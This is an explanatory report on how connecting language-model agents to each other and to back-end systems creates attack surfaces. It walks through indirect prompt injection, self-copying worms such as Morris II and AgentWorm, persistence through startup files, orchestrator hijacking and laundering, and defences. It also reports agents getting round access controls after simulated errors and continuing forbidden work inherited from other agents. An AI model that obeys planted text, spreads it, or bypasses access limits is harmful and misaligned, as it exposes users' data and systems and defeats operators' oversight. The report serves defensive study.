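# Attack surfaces created when language models are connected to each other and to back-end systems

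## How language models are connected, and why data can act as instructions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, adds a token to the text, and repeats. In a plain chatbot, a person reads the output. Companies now also connect LLMs to other software. An agent is an LLM set up to pursue a task in several steps by calling tools. A tool is any function that the surrounding software runs when the model's output includes a call to it, such as querying a database, running a shell command or sending an email. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass text to one another to complete a task. Behind the agents is the back end, which consists of the databases, internal services and release systems that users do not access directly.

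A hypothetical help desk has three agents. A reader summarises incoming tickets, a planner decides how to handle each one, and a record-writer changes entries in the customer database. Anyone can file a ticket. Customers cannot log in to the database, but their words, or the reader's summary of them, become part of the text that the planner and record-writer use. A system's attack surface is every point at which an outsider's input can influence it, and here it extends from the ticket form to the customer records. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in a sealed-off chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

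### One stream of text

Before the reader processes a ticket, ordinary software assembles its input. The software usually puts the developer's standing instructions first, then the request for this particular job, then the ticket, and the model receives them all as one sequence of tokens. Markers label each part as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Companies train their models to give the developer's text precedence over the user's, and to treat tool output only as information. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the model has only a learned tendency to discount instructions in tool output. Nothing in the computation prevents those instructions from steering what the model writes next.

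Older software had a similar problem and mostly solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and attackers used to type fragments of SQL into web forms, which careless programs then pasted into their own queries. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that LLMs offer no equivalent, because a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the "next token". David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was.

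Laboratory evidence suggests that role labels matter less than their designers hoped. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained to recognise which of five role labels had been placed around a passage of web text, using only the model's internal activations. Because the same passages appeared under every label, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect on the activations. It was then applied to a short conversation about gardening with an open-weight model. On average, it gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when all labels were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's. The style of the passages had outweighed the label, and the same pattern appeared in other models. The measure also has some predictive value.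 Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where it found the most.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point as a theorem. Suppose a perfect statistician looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, the two being equally likely beforehand. The lowest achievable error is

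½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98 the statistician still errs 1% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when the overlap does.

Some overlap is certain at the model's input, where the word "should" has the same numerical vector in a developer's instruction as in a ticket. Deeper in the model, representations also reflect position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. Training might push the two sets very far apart, and the theorem would then permit a tiny error rate. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but gives little information about how often attacks succeed in practice. Its security property is also modest. It requires only that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and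 stored memories stay the same when someone re-encodes a text without changing its meaning. A plainly worded planted command does change the meaning, so a model could satisfy the property and still follow the command.

The exemptions may matter more to an engineer than the theorem itself. The theorem does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that meet only at a controlled interface, or systems where a policy engine outside the model controls which tool calls run.

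Others have tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) leaves a token's vector unchanged when the token belongs to an instruction and applies a fixed rotation to it when the token belongs to data. An outsider who writes only the words of an email cannot undo the rotation. The method requires knowing in advance which text is data. This is easy for an email client, because the contents of emails are always data. It is harder at the help desk, because the planner has to act on the reader's summary, which makes the summary something like an instruction, even though its material comes from a stranger's ticket.

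Models have become much harder to mislead. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in 2026 that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes another of its models, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of such attacks. But an attacker may still succeed by trying repeatedly, for example by submitting as many help desk tickets as the form allows. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

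### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people assumed the attacker was a user typing into a chatbot to get round its developer's instructions. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described an attacker who never talks to the model. This attacker plants instructions in content that a model will later read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code library, and waits for somebody else's assistant to fetch it. Greshake and colleagues called this indirect prompt injection.

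Researchers built mock applications on OpenAI's models and gave them tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes. The applications used only content prepared in advance and could not reach real systems. In one demonstration, an email assistant read a message containing planted instructions and sent those instructions on to its user's contacts. In another, the model saved part of the planted text to its long-term notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to look at the notes, and then it followed the instructions again. In a third, a short planted text led the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

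The team also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, by opening local web pages in a browser whose sidebar let the assistant read them. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden requests but followed the same kind of request when it came from the page, evidently because its filters checked only the chat box.

Greshake and colleagues showed that their attacks were possible but reported no success rates. They planted nothing on the public web and had no access to some of the commercial products they worried about. Their attempts to influence a code-completion tool worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs. They left systems of several agents, which were mostly experimental in 2023, to future work. In particular, they named the spread of injections from one agent to another and the deception of a supervising model.

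### Ways of joining models

Systems that connect language models are now a standard product. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a widely read guide for developers, starts from a single LLM with search, tools and memory attached. It then divides larger systems into workflows, where the programmer fixes the path in code, and agents, where the model chooses its own next step. Microsoft's Agent Framework has five ready-made patterns for connecting agents, which can run one after another, run in parallel, hand over control, share a group conversation, or work under a manager. All five patterns reached stable release in both of the framework's programming languages in July 2026.

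In a fixed chain, the simplest arrangement to follow, each model works on the output of the one before it, and the programmer can put an ordinary software check between any two steps. A setting that a developer could easily overlook controls how much text moves along the chain. In Microsoft's version, each agent by default receives the previous agent's whole conversation, including everything that agent was given to read, but developers can restrict this to the previous agent's responses. At the help desk, the planner would receive the customer's original ticket by default, but only the reader's summary under the restricted setting.

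An orchestrator decides which agent acts next and with what instructions. It can be as simple as a router that sends refund requests to one specialist agent and technical faults to another. Microsoft's *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) says most multi-agent systems start this way, and describes the next stage, in which specialists pass cases to each other along routes the developer has allowed. An orchestrator can also be a manager agent, which has far more discretion. As Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) explains, the manager turns a goal into a plan, assigns the parts to specialists, checks progress after each round and revises the plan when work stalls. The developer picks the specialists and limits the number of rounds, and the manager decides the rest. Its plan therefore depends on what the specialists report, including specialists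 that read web pages.

Agents can also communicate without exchanging messages, through a memory that one writes and another reads later. Nearly every agent has tools that connect it to back-end services, often through a common standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) similarly connects agents built by different parties. Each connection adds a way for outside text to enter the system and spread through it, and a set of permissions that instructions in the text could exploit.

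| Connection | New entry point | New carrier for text | New permissions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | Whatever the earlier models read | Each model's output, and often the full conversation | Those of every later model in the chain |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Anything a specialist reads and reports back | Reports going up, assignments coming down | The orchestrator's power to set any specialist to work |
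| Shared memory | Anything an agent saves | Stored notes, which outlast the session | Those of whichever agent reads the note later |
| Tools and back-end services | Results that a tool returns | The contents of calls and replies | Those of the account under which the tool runs |

### Whose authority

The failure that can occur at the far end of such a connection has long been known in computer security as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating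 system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but it could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Such a component is called a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the component to use it for them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would supply a capability for the debugging file, the company would supply one for the statistics file, and the compiler would use each for its own purpose.

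That remedy relies on the compiler's code writing statistics in one place and debugging output in another. An LLM has no such separation because it forms its next action from its entire input at once. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", whose designers can limit the damage but not remove the confusion. David C recommends reducing an LLM's privileges to those of any party whose text it processes, a rule of thumb that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers should have only the tools that a stranger should be allowed to use.

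In a chain of agents, the rule is useful only if it keeps applying as text passes from one agent to the next. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The boundary between the ticket form and the reader is obvious on a diagram of the help desk. The one between the reader and the planner is easy to miss, since both agents belong to the company and the message between them looks like internal correspondence. If privileges drop when the reader opens the ticket but are restored when the planner opens the summary, the system is no longer treating the stranger's text as coming from a stranger.

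Least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs, limits what a confused deputy can do. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes how organisations come to grant agents too much access. A team might give an agent read access because that is quick, then decide it should also repair the faults it finds and grant broader write access than the repairs require. An agent might also have access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each of which looked low-risk to whoever approved it, but which together permit a sequence of actions that nobody approved. Microsoft recommends narrow roles built around single tasks, extra permissions that expire when the task ends, and a fresh permission check by every downstream service on every call, so that no service simply trusts the orchestrator. On this view, telling the agent in its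 prompt what it may do does not create a boundary.

Dividing the work among several agents can help here. Microsoft also advises developers to build agents as small components with isolated permissions that start at zero. In its retail example, the agents for store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory each have their own identity and can access only their own resources. At the help desk, the agent that reads tickets could then write a bad summary if misled, but do nothing else. How much this helps depends on what the agent that edits records does with the summary. If the database checks only that this agent may edit customer records, a planted request to edit another customer's record will pass. The database would also need to check which customer the ticket came from.

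### The help desk in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the connections between agents change the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose first that all three agents read outside text, perhaps because each opens the ticket, and that a malicious ticket has a 5% chance of misleading each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misleads none of them is 0.95³, or about 85.7%, so the chance that it misleads at least one is about 14.3%.

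If only the reader agent sees the ticket, a planted instruction has to pass through all three agents to reach the database. If each agent relays it 80% of the time, it gets there about 51% of the time (0.8³). With six agents instead of three, the chance of misleading at least one rises to about 26.5%, while the chance of the instruction passing through all of them falls to about 26%. Whether a longer chain is safer therefore depends on whether the later agents are more places to attack or more obstacles to get past, and a real system can contain both.

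Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the agents fail independently, but shared message history or a common model can make them fail together. By default, Microsoft's chains give the planner the ticket along with the summary, so a planted instruction reaches the planner even if the reader drops it. If all three agents run on the same LLM, wording that misleads one will probably mislead the next, and the findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that even different models share some of the weakness. In the extreme case where the three agents always fail together, the chance of misleading at least one drops from 14.3% to 5%, but the chance of misleading all three rises from one in 8,000 to one in 20, and the relay delivers its instruction 80% of the time instead of 51%. A designer who relies on the planner to catch the reader's mistakes has lost most of that protection.

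Measured attack rates show the same dependence across repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 98% by the twentieth, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some test situations and hardly ever in others. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A single failure rate would therefore not describe the reader, the planner and the record-writer, even if all three ran on one model, because they read different things and have different tools.

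## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

In the help desk relay, a planted instruction reached the database only if each agent happened to pass it on. An attacker can improve the odds by planting text that leads a model to copy that text into its output. The next model then receives the instruction whole and may copy it in turn. Researchers call such text a worm, after the programs that spread between computers without human help. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) uses "AI worm" in a second sense, to mean malware that relies on a model for decisions human hackers used to make.

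### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early example, described in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, and named it Morris II after the 1988 internet worm. Their target was an email assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When the user wants a draft, the assistant searches their stored correspondence and adds the most relevant emails to the model's input. A planted email sits in the store until a search retrieves it. The model then copies the planted text into the draft, along with private details from the other retrieved emails. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and the cycle can repeat there. The private details go to the recipient and never reach the attacker, so the harm Cohen and colleagues had in mind was embarrassment.

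They tested the worm on their own assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, the full sequence of retrieval, copying and leaking succeeded in about 20% of replies and about the same share of drafts that expanded on the user's own text. At that rate, an assistant that drafts ten emails a day would compromise about two others a day on average, which is enough for fast growth. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a revised version of the study, reports that each assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days.

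Retrieval was the main limit on the spread. In a separate test where retrieval was assumed to succeed, copying and leaking succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh assistant in a chain, and 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth. The simulation also treated every draft as sent, although a person who read the draft first could have noticed the extra text.

Cohen and colleagues ran their experiments in a laboratory and reported their findings to OpenAI, Google and LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building such assistants. They also proposed a filter that compares a model's output with its input and flags the output if the two are too similar. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. At that rate, an office that sends 1,000 AI-drafted emails a day would see about 15 false alarms.

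### Copying inside one system

Morris II spread between assistants that belonged to different people. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) was the first detailed test of the same idea inside a single multi-agent system, where most agents never see outside content. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long since superseded, so its success rates are out of date, but its comparisons between set-ups are still informative.

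In each simulated application, the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents, with roles such as strategist, summariser and editor, refined its output. Lee and Tiwari wrote 120 user instructions and paired each with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and malicious links), for a total of 360 pairs. An attack succeeded if the last agent produced the harmful output without revealing the planted text. Data theft was harder because at least three agents with different tools had to cooperate.

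The applications used global messaging, in which every agent receives the complete message history, and local messaging, in which each agent receives only part of the history, from the agents before it. Microsoft's framework offers developers a similar choice. For comparison, Lee and Tiwari also tested planted text that led the first agent to pass on an order once but did not keep copying itself.

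In the three simpler kinds of attack under global messaging, the success rate of self-copying text was 13.92% higher than that of non-copying text on GPT-4o and 209% higher on GPT-3.5. The 209% must be a relative increase, and the 13.92% presumably is too. If non-copying text had succeeded a hypothetical 20% of the time on GPT-3.5, self-copying text would have succeeded about 62% of the time.

Local messaging, in which agents don't share a history, made self-copying text about 20% less successful, because the attack ends if one agent fails to pass the text on. Local messaging reduced the success of non-copying text much more, and that text rarely got past the second agent.

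Data theft did not follow this pattern. Self-copying text did better with three agents, but under global messaging, non-copying text did better by an average of 8.48% as the number of agents grew. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying made the theft harder because every agent had to reproduce the planted text as well as do its part of the theft. Adding agents can therefore hinder an attacker even when each agent is easy to mislead.

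### Do stronger models do more damage?

Lee and Tiwari concluded that GPT-4o resisted attacks better than GPT-3.5 but was more dangerous once misled. As evidence of its greater resistance, they reported that GPT-4o "ignored" 66% of self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%. These figures are almost certainly shares of failed attacks, although the paper's text presents them as shares of all attacks. They come from a chart that breaks down why attacks failed, and all its other categories are kinds of failure, such as a garbled copy or an agent error. Reading the figures as shares of failures also resolves a contradiction, since Lee and Tiwari begin the same passage by observing that GPT-3.5 was harder to infect than GPT-4o.

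If 80% of attacks on a model succeed, and the model ignores the planted text in 66% of the rest, it ignores only about 13% of all attacks. According to these figures, when attacks failed, GPT-4o had mostly ignored the planted text, while GPT-3.5 had mostly tried to follow it but made mistakes.

The second half of the conclusion rests partly on GPT-4o's smaller share of garbled copies and confused actions. That share is smaller partly because ignored attacks make up 66% of GPT-4o's failures, which leaves 34% for all other kinds, compared with 91% for GPT-3.5. The higher success rate of attacks on GPT-4o is better evidence, and a model that follows complicated instructions well plausibly also follows an attacker's well. But the comparison covered only two models from one company, and each test recorded only whether the attack reached its goal, not how much damage followed.

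### A town of agents

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, rather than in a chain set by the programmer. One agent started out compromised. The planted text took an average of 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a town of 10 and 6.3 in a town of 20. The ratios they give for larger towns work out at about 7 turns for 30 agents, 9.7 for 40 and 10.7 for 50.

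The spread followed a logistic curve, which is slow at first, steep in the middle and flat at the end. The text can reach a new agent only when a compromised agent meets an uncompromised one. At first there are few compromised agents to do the spreading, and at the end there are few uncompromised agents left to meet. If i of N agents are compromised, the rate of growth is approximately

di/dt = r × i × (1 − i/N),

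where r depends on how often agents talk and how often a conversation passes the text on. Suppose that each of 10 agents talks to one partner per turn and that every mixed conversation transmits the text. The expected number compromised then runs roughly 1, 2, 3.8, 6.4, 9 and 10, so the text reaches everyone at about turn 5. The measured 4.7 is so close that nearly every mixed conversation in the small town must have passed the text on.

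Lee and Tiwari read the results as a sign that spread becomes more efficient in larger populations, because the number of turns grew more slowly than the number of agents. Logistic growth predicts the same pattern without any gain in efficiency. While the number of compromised agents is doubling each turn, a town twice the size needs only about one extra turn.

The spread also depended on the agents' memory. Before speaking, each agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest for relevance, recency and importance, and an LLM assigned the importance score. Without manipulation, GPT-4o gave the planted text an average of 1.94 out of 10, and the spread died out after three turns because other memories outranked it. The full spread occurred only with a version of the text that also influenced the scoring and received a 10. An LLM that ranks memories is therefore part of the attack surface.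 A score that ordinary software computed from something such as the speaker's identity would not have had this weakness.

### Labelling where text came from

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari tried putting the responding agent's name in front of each response, so that the next agent could distinguish another agent's output from a user's request. This is a simple form of provenance, a record of where a piece of text came from and which components it has passed through.

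Used alone, the tag reduced the success rate of attacks by only 5%. It worked far better when combined with other defences that had also done badly alone. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time when developers' software also repeated the user's instructions around each agent's response, and 3% of the time when agents also had a standing instruction never to alter the user's request. No attacks succeeded when a special symbol also marked which text came from agents.

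There is some reason to doubt that zero. The symbol alone had also stopped every attack, until Lee and Tiwari adapted their attack to it and 76% of attempts succeeded. They wrote all their attacks by hand, and they warn that automated search can find wording that defeats such defences. The tag is also just another label in the text, so it has the weakness that Ye and colleagues found in role labels. At the help desk, the tag would identify the reader as the source of a summary whose contents came from a stranger, so a useful record would have to trace those contents back to the ticket.

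### Why a reloaded file makes a message last

The attacks in Lee and Tiwari's chains ended when the task did. Newer agents run for weeks and keep files, so a planted instruction can survive longer.

An LLM retains nothing from one session to the next, so many agent programs rebuild its input from text files that hold the agent's standing rules, notes and pending jobs. A message from a stranger normally disappears when the session ends, but if the agent can be led to write it into one of these files, the software will load it again at the start of every session. The message also gains authority, because it now appears among the agent's own rules. The instructions that Greshake and colleagues planted in an assistant's notes took effect only when the user asked for the notes, whereas instructions in automatically loaded files need no such request.

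In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe the danger as three events in sequence: outside text enters a file, the software later puts the file into the model's input, and the model then takes a consequential action. Each event may be permitted, and days may separate them. Zha and Wang argue that reading threatens an agent's integrity as well as secrecy, because the text can change what the agent does next. Security engineers usually treat reading as a threat to secrecy and associate threats to integrity with writing.

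### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; originally titled *ClawWorm*) tested self-copying instructions on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, with access to files, a command shell and messaging apps. It loads its startup files into the model's input at every session without checking who last changed them.

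The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. They tested every combination of five models, three routes of infection (a web page, an add-on package and a direct message) and three kinds of harmful action, running 50 trials of each, or 2,250 in all. A trial counted as a success only if the planted text entered the startup file, the harmful action ran after a restart, and the agent later passed the text on during ordinary conversation.

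Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. Success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Add-on packages were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and first attempts succeeded 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results are weak evidence about the models that have improved most against prompt injection.

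In a further 90 trials, every infected file still contained the text after five restarts. In chains limited to five steps, the text travelled an average of 4.8 steps through add-on packages and 4.1 through web pages, because each new agent received an exact copy. It averaged 3.0 steps through direct messages, where a model had to write the text out again each time and it became vaguer with each version. Copies of Morris II also deteriorated late in a chain.

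Zhang and colleagues used their laboratory success rates to project an epidemic. If each compromised agent meets five others per cycle and 40% of those encounters succeed, it initially compromises two more agents per cycle. At an 84% success rate, it compromises 4.2. Without repairs, the infection grows whenever this number is above one. Even if operators clean up half of the infected agents in every cycle, the infected share settles at 37% to 58% in the model, because cleaned agents can be reinfected. But the projection applies laboratory rates to a population in which every agent has the same number of contacts. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, since busy channels dilute a planted message and people may notice odd requests.

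The team also tested Hermes, an agent program with a separate codebase and extra security checks. An adapted attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on one model, compared with 91% for the corresponding route on OpenClaw. The extra checks helped, but the weakness is not limited to OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues reported the flaws to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the paper and withheld the parts of the attack most useful to imitators.

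### Across platforms

In a study released in May 2026, Zha and Wang examined whether planted text could cross from one agent program to another. They built an analyser that searches a program's source code for files whose contents end up in the model's input, and found 31 such files in three widely used open-source programs. The programs loaded 26 of them as part of the user's request, and models followed planted instructions more often there than among the background rules.

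All three programs were vulnerable. The text spread from a single message through three agents on each program, and through a chain of three agents that crossed between programs over a shared messaging channel. Nobody had to click or reply, because these agents run at set intervals and reread their list of jobs each time. The text also passed from an agent with few permissions to one that could run code, which then followed it using its own permissions. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the request comes from another agent instead of a customer.

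The study reports 100% compliance from both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but doesn't give the number of trials, so the figure is better taken as evidence that the attack worked than as a success rate. Both models were small and inexpensive, and neither was new by 2026. Zha and Wang notified the maintainers of all three programs, and the paper does not name the programs while the maintainers work on repairs.

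Some evidence comes from newer systems. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding weaknesses, had discovered self-copying injections in simulated environments. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents copied the text into their own emails and files, and that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation. The company plans to train future models against such copying.

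### Spread without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without an outsider planting it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, after reports that OpenAI agents had exchanged information on an unauthorised message board during an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside investigation counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack.

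In 20 test scenarios, Wu and colleagues gave agents either an ordinary task or a half-finished one in which a previous agent had already started doing something forbidden. Four model set-ups caused harm in 0% to 5% of the ordinary tasks and 40% to 95% of the inherited ones. Harm was also 5 to 45 percentage points more common with inherited work than with a direct request for the same harmful result. An agent that would refuse a harmful request may therefore continue harmful work that another agent has started, which matters wherever agents hand over unfinished jobs. However, the researchers created the unsafe work with a modified model and observed only a single handover each time, so they did not show unsafe behaviour spreading by itself.

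*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a case that is even harder to contain. Trading agents can influence each other through the market while all working as designed, so a defence that relies on isolating compromised agents will find none to isolate.

### Stopping the spread

Zhang and colleagues first tried written warnings, taken from advice that OpenClaw users give each other. General warnings reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55% across four models. The most specific warning, which told the agent never to change its own files at the request of outsiders, reduced it to 37%. The agent read the warning and the planted text from the same file and often gave them equal weight.

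Controls outside the model did more, but they differed in what they stopped.

| Stage of the attack | No added control | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text enters the startup file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful action runs after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the commands an agent may run blocked the harmful action, so the combined success rate fell to zero. But agents kept storing and passing on the text almost as often as before. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent carrying the text could become harmful later if its permissions changed. A sandbox, which confines the agent's tools to a temporary environment, discarded every change to the startup file at the end of the session, so there was nothing to reload.

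OpenClaw includes a sandbox, but all 82 readable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on the code-sharing site GitHub had it switched off. Most of those files were templates or backups, and people who publish their settings may not be typical users. Still, the researchers' recommendation to switch the sandbox on by default seems sensible.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether an agent passed the text on by sending it a routine prompt in a fresh channel, so their sandbox result doesn't rule out an agent relaying a message during the session in which it arrives. When Zha and Wang removed one program's permission to write files, the text no longer lasted but could still spread this way. When they removed the permission to send messages instead, the text could no longer spread but could still last. Only removing both permissions stopped both, and that left the agent unable to do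 its normal work.

The proposed defence, RTW-A, tracks outside text instead of removing permissions outright. The software labels every file that outside text may have influenced and keeps it out of the input of any model that can still take high-risk actions. It prevents any change to the agent's core rules while the agent is running. Notes enter long-term memory only if they fit a fixed format. Once a model has read anything untrusted, the software blocks its high-risk actions or requires approval for them until something other than the model clears the text.

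Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence of write, reload and action under these rules. The proof is short because the rules forbid the steps directly. The difficulty is in meeting its assumptions, chiefly that the software intercepts every relevant read and action and never loses a label. In tests on one of the three programs, RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They say ordinary work continued undisturbed, but they have not yet published measurements of the overhead.

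That drawback could be serious for a chain of agents. The help desk's reader would count as contaminated as soon as it opened a ticket, and RTW-A's list of high-risk actions includes sending a message to another agent, so the reader could not forward a summary to the planner on its own. A person would have to approve the summary, or ordinary software would have to reduce it to something the software can check, such as a customer number and a category from a fixed list.

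## Misleading the component that directs the other agents

Zha and Wang counted sending a message to another agent as a high-risk action. The risk is greatest when the recipient is an orchestrator, because other agents act on its next decision. An attacker may be able to influence that decision with one false report, and then doesn't need text that copies itself from agent to agent.

An orchestrator relies on coordination messages from other agents to choose which agent acts next. In these messages, an agent may report that it has finished a step, could not open a file, or lacks a tool the job needs. In Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system from Microsoft, the orchestrator is a manager agent that reads every reply, and nothing in the system checks its choices, according to Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*. Such a manager is useful because many tasks cannot be planned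 fully in advance.

Suppose the help desk's planner works this way, and the reader agent reports that a ticket cannot proceed until the record-writer changes an account. If the reader agent took that statement from the ticket, the stranger who wrote the ticket has chosen which agent runs next and what it does.

### From a false report to a real command

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) called misleading the directing component control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order in which the parts of a program run. They showed that, in several multi-agent frameworks, hostile content could take over the communication between agents and cause the system to invoke dangerous ones. At worst, the system ran an attacker's code on the user's device or leaked sensitive data from the container meant to isolate it.

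In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits rebuilt the target system with Google's Agent Development Kit. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise a web page, and the orchestrator gives the job to a web agent. The page's content leads the web agent to hand work to a second agent that can run code, and that agent runs the code the page supplied. Trail of Bits presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

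Triedman and colleagues found that such attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection, and even when an agent recognised the content as unsafe. The web agent cannot run code, so it has no dangerous act to refuse, and it passes on what it found. The orchestrator receives this as a report from one of its own agents about what the task requires. The code agent might well have refused the same request from a web page, but its instructions come from inside the system, as usual. Triedman and colleagues call this process laundering. It is the confused deputy problem spread over several components, each of which trusts the one before it.

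False error messages suit this purpose because agents already respond to genuine ones by trying something else. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated everyday faults such as missing files, refused permissions and unavailable web pages, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent did at least one thing the researchers rated medium or high risk, such as searching far beyond the task or getting round an access control. Among 406 successful runs without errors, they found one medium-risk act and no high-risk ones.

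Attackers can exploit these agents by inventing an error, because the agents tend to look for ways around errors even without an attack. In a trial run, a Magentic-One agent on GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website. It guessed at other addresses, then found the researcher's code repositories and read every text file in them. One contained a well-known set of safety test questions, including requests about biological weapons, and OpenAI blocked the account. Several of the systems in the study had full access to files and a command shell, so more restricted agents might do less damage.

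### What newer models do

No published study appears to have repeated the 2025 experiments unchanged on current models. The closest 2026 tests use a different attack, attacker or kind of harm.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested two unmodified commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, by planting forged records in a store of files and asking 180 questions about fictional events. Each forgery had visible faults, such as a date earlier than the record it claimed to correct. When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself, one kind of forgery misled it once in 180 runs. When it had to rely on a sub-agent running the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, the same forgery produced 20 wrong answers. Under a heavier attack with five forged documents, the same change raised the number of wrong answers from one to 75. Neither attack produced any wrong answers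 when the sub-agent also ran Opus 5.

The summaries often left out a warning sign. In the heavier attack, when Opus 5 opened the file itself, it pointed out the record's missing provenance in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. In a separate comparison, models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but 46% of the time when the identical text arrived as a message from a peer.

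Models resisted ordinary indirect injection, an explicit instruction to the reader, wherever Wang and Mannby tried it, but a false record containing no instruction often fooled them. The near-zero figures for strong models apply only to forgeries that a careful reader can spot. Another kind of forgery fooled Codex in 172 of 180 runs with no sub-agent involved. The only harm in the experiment was wrong answers. An orchestrator might choose its next agent based on a wrong answer, but the experiment did not test this.

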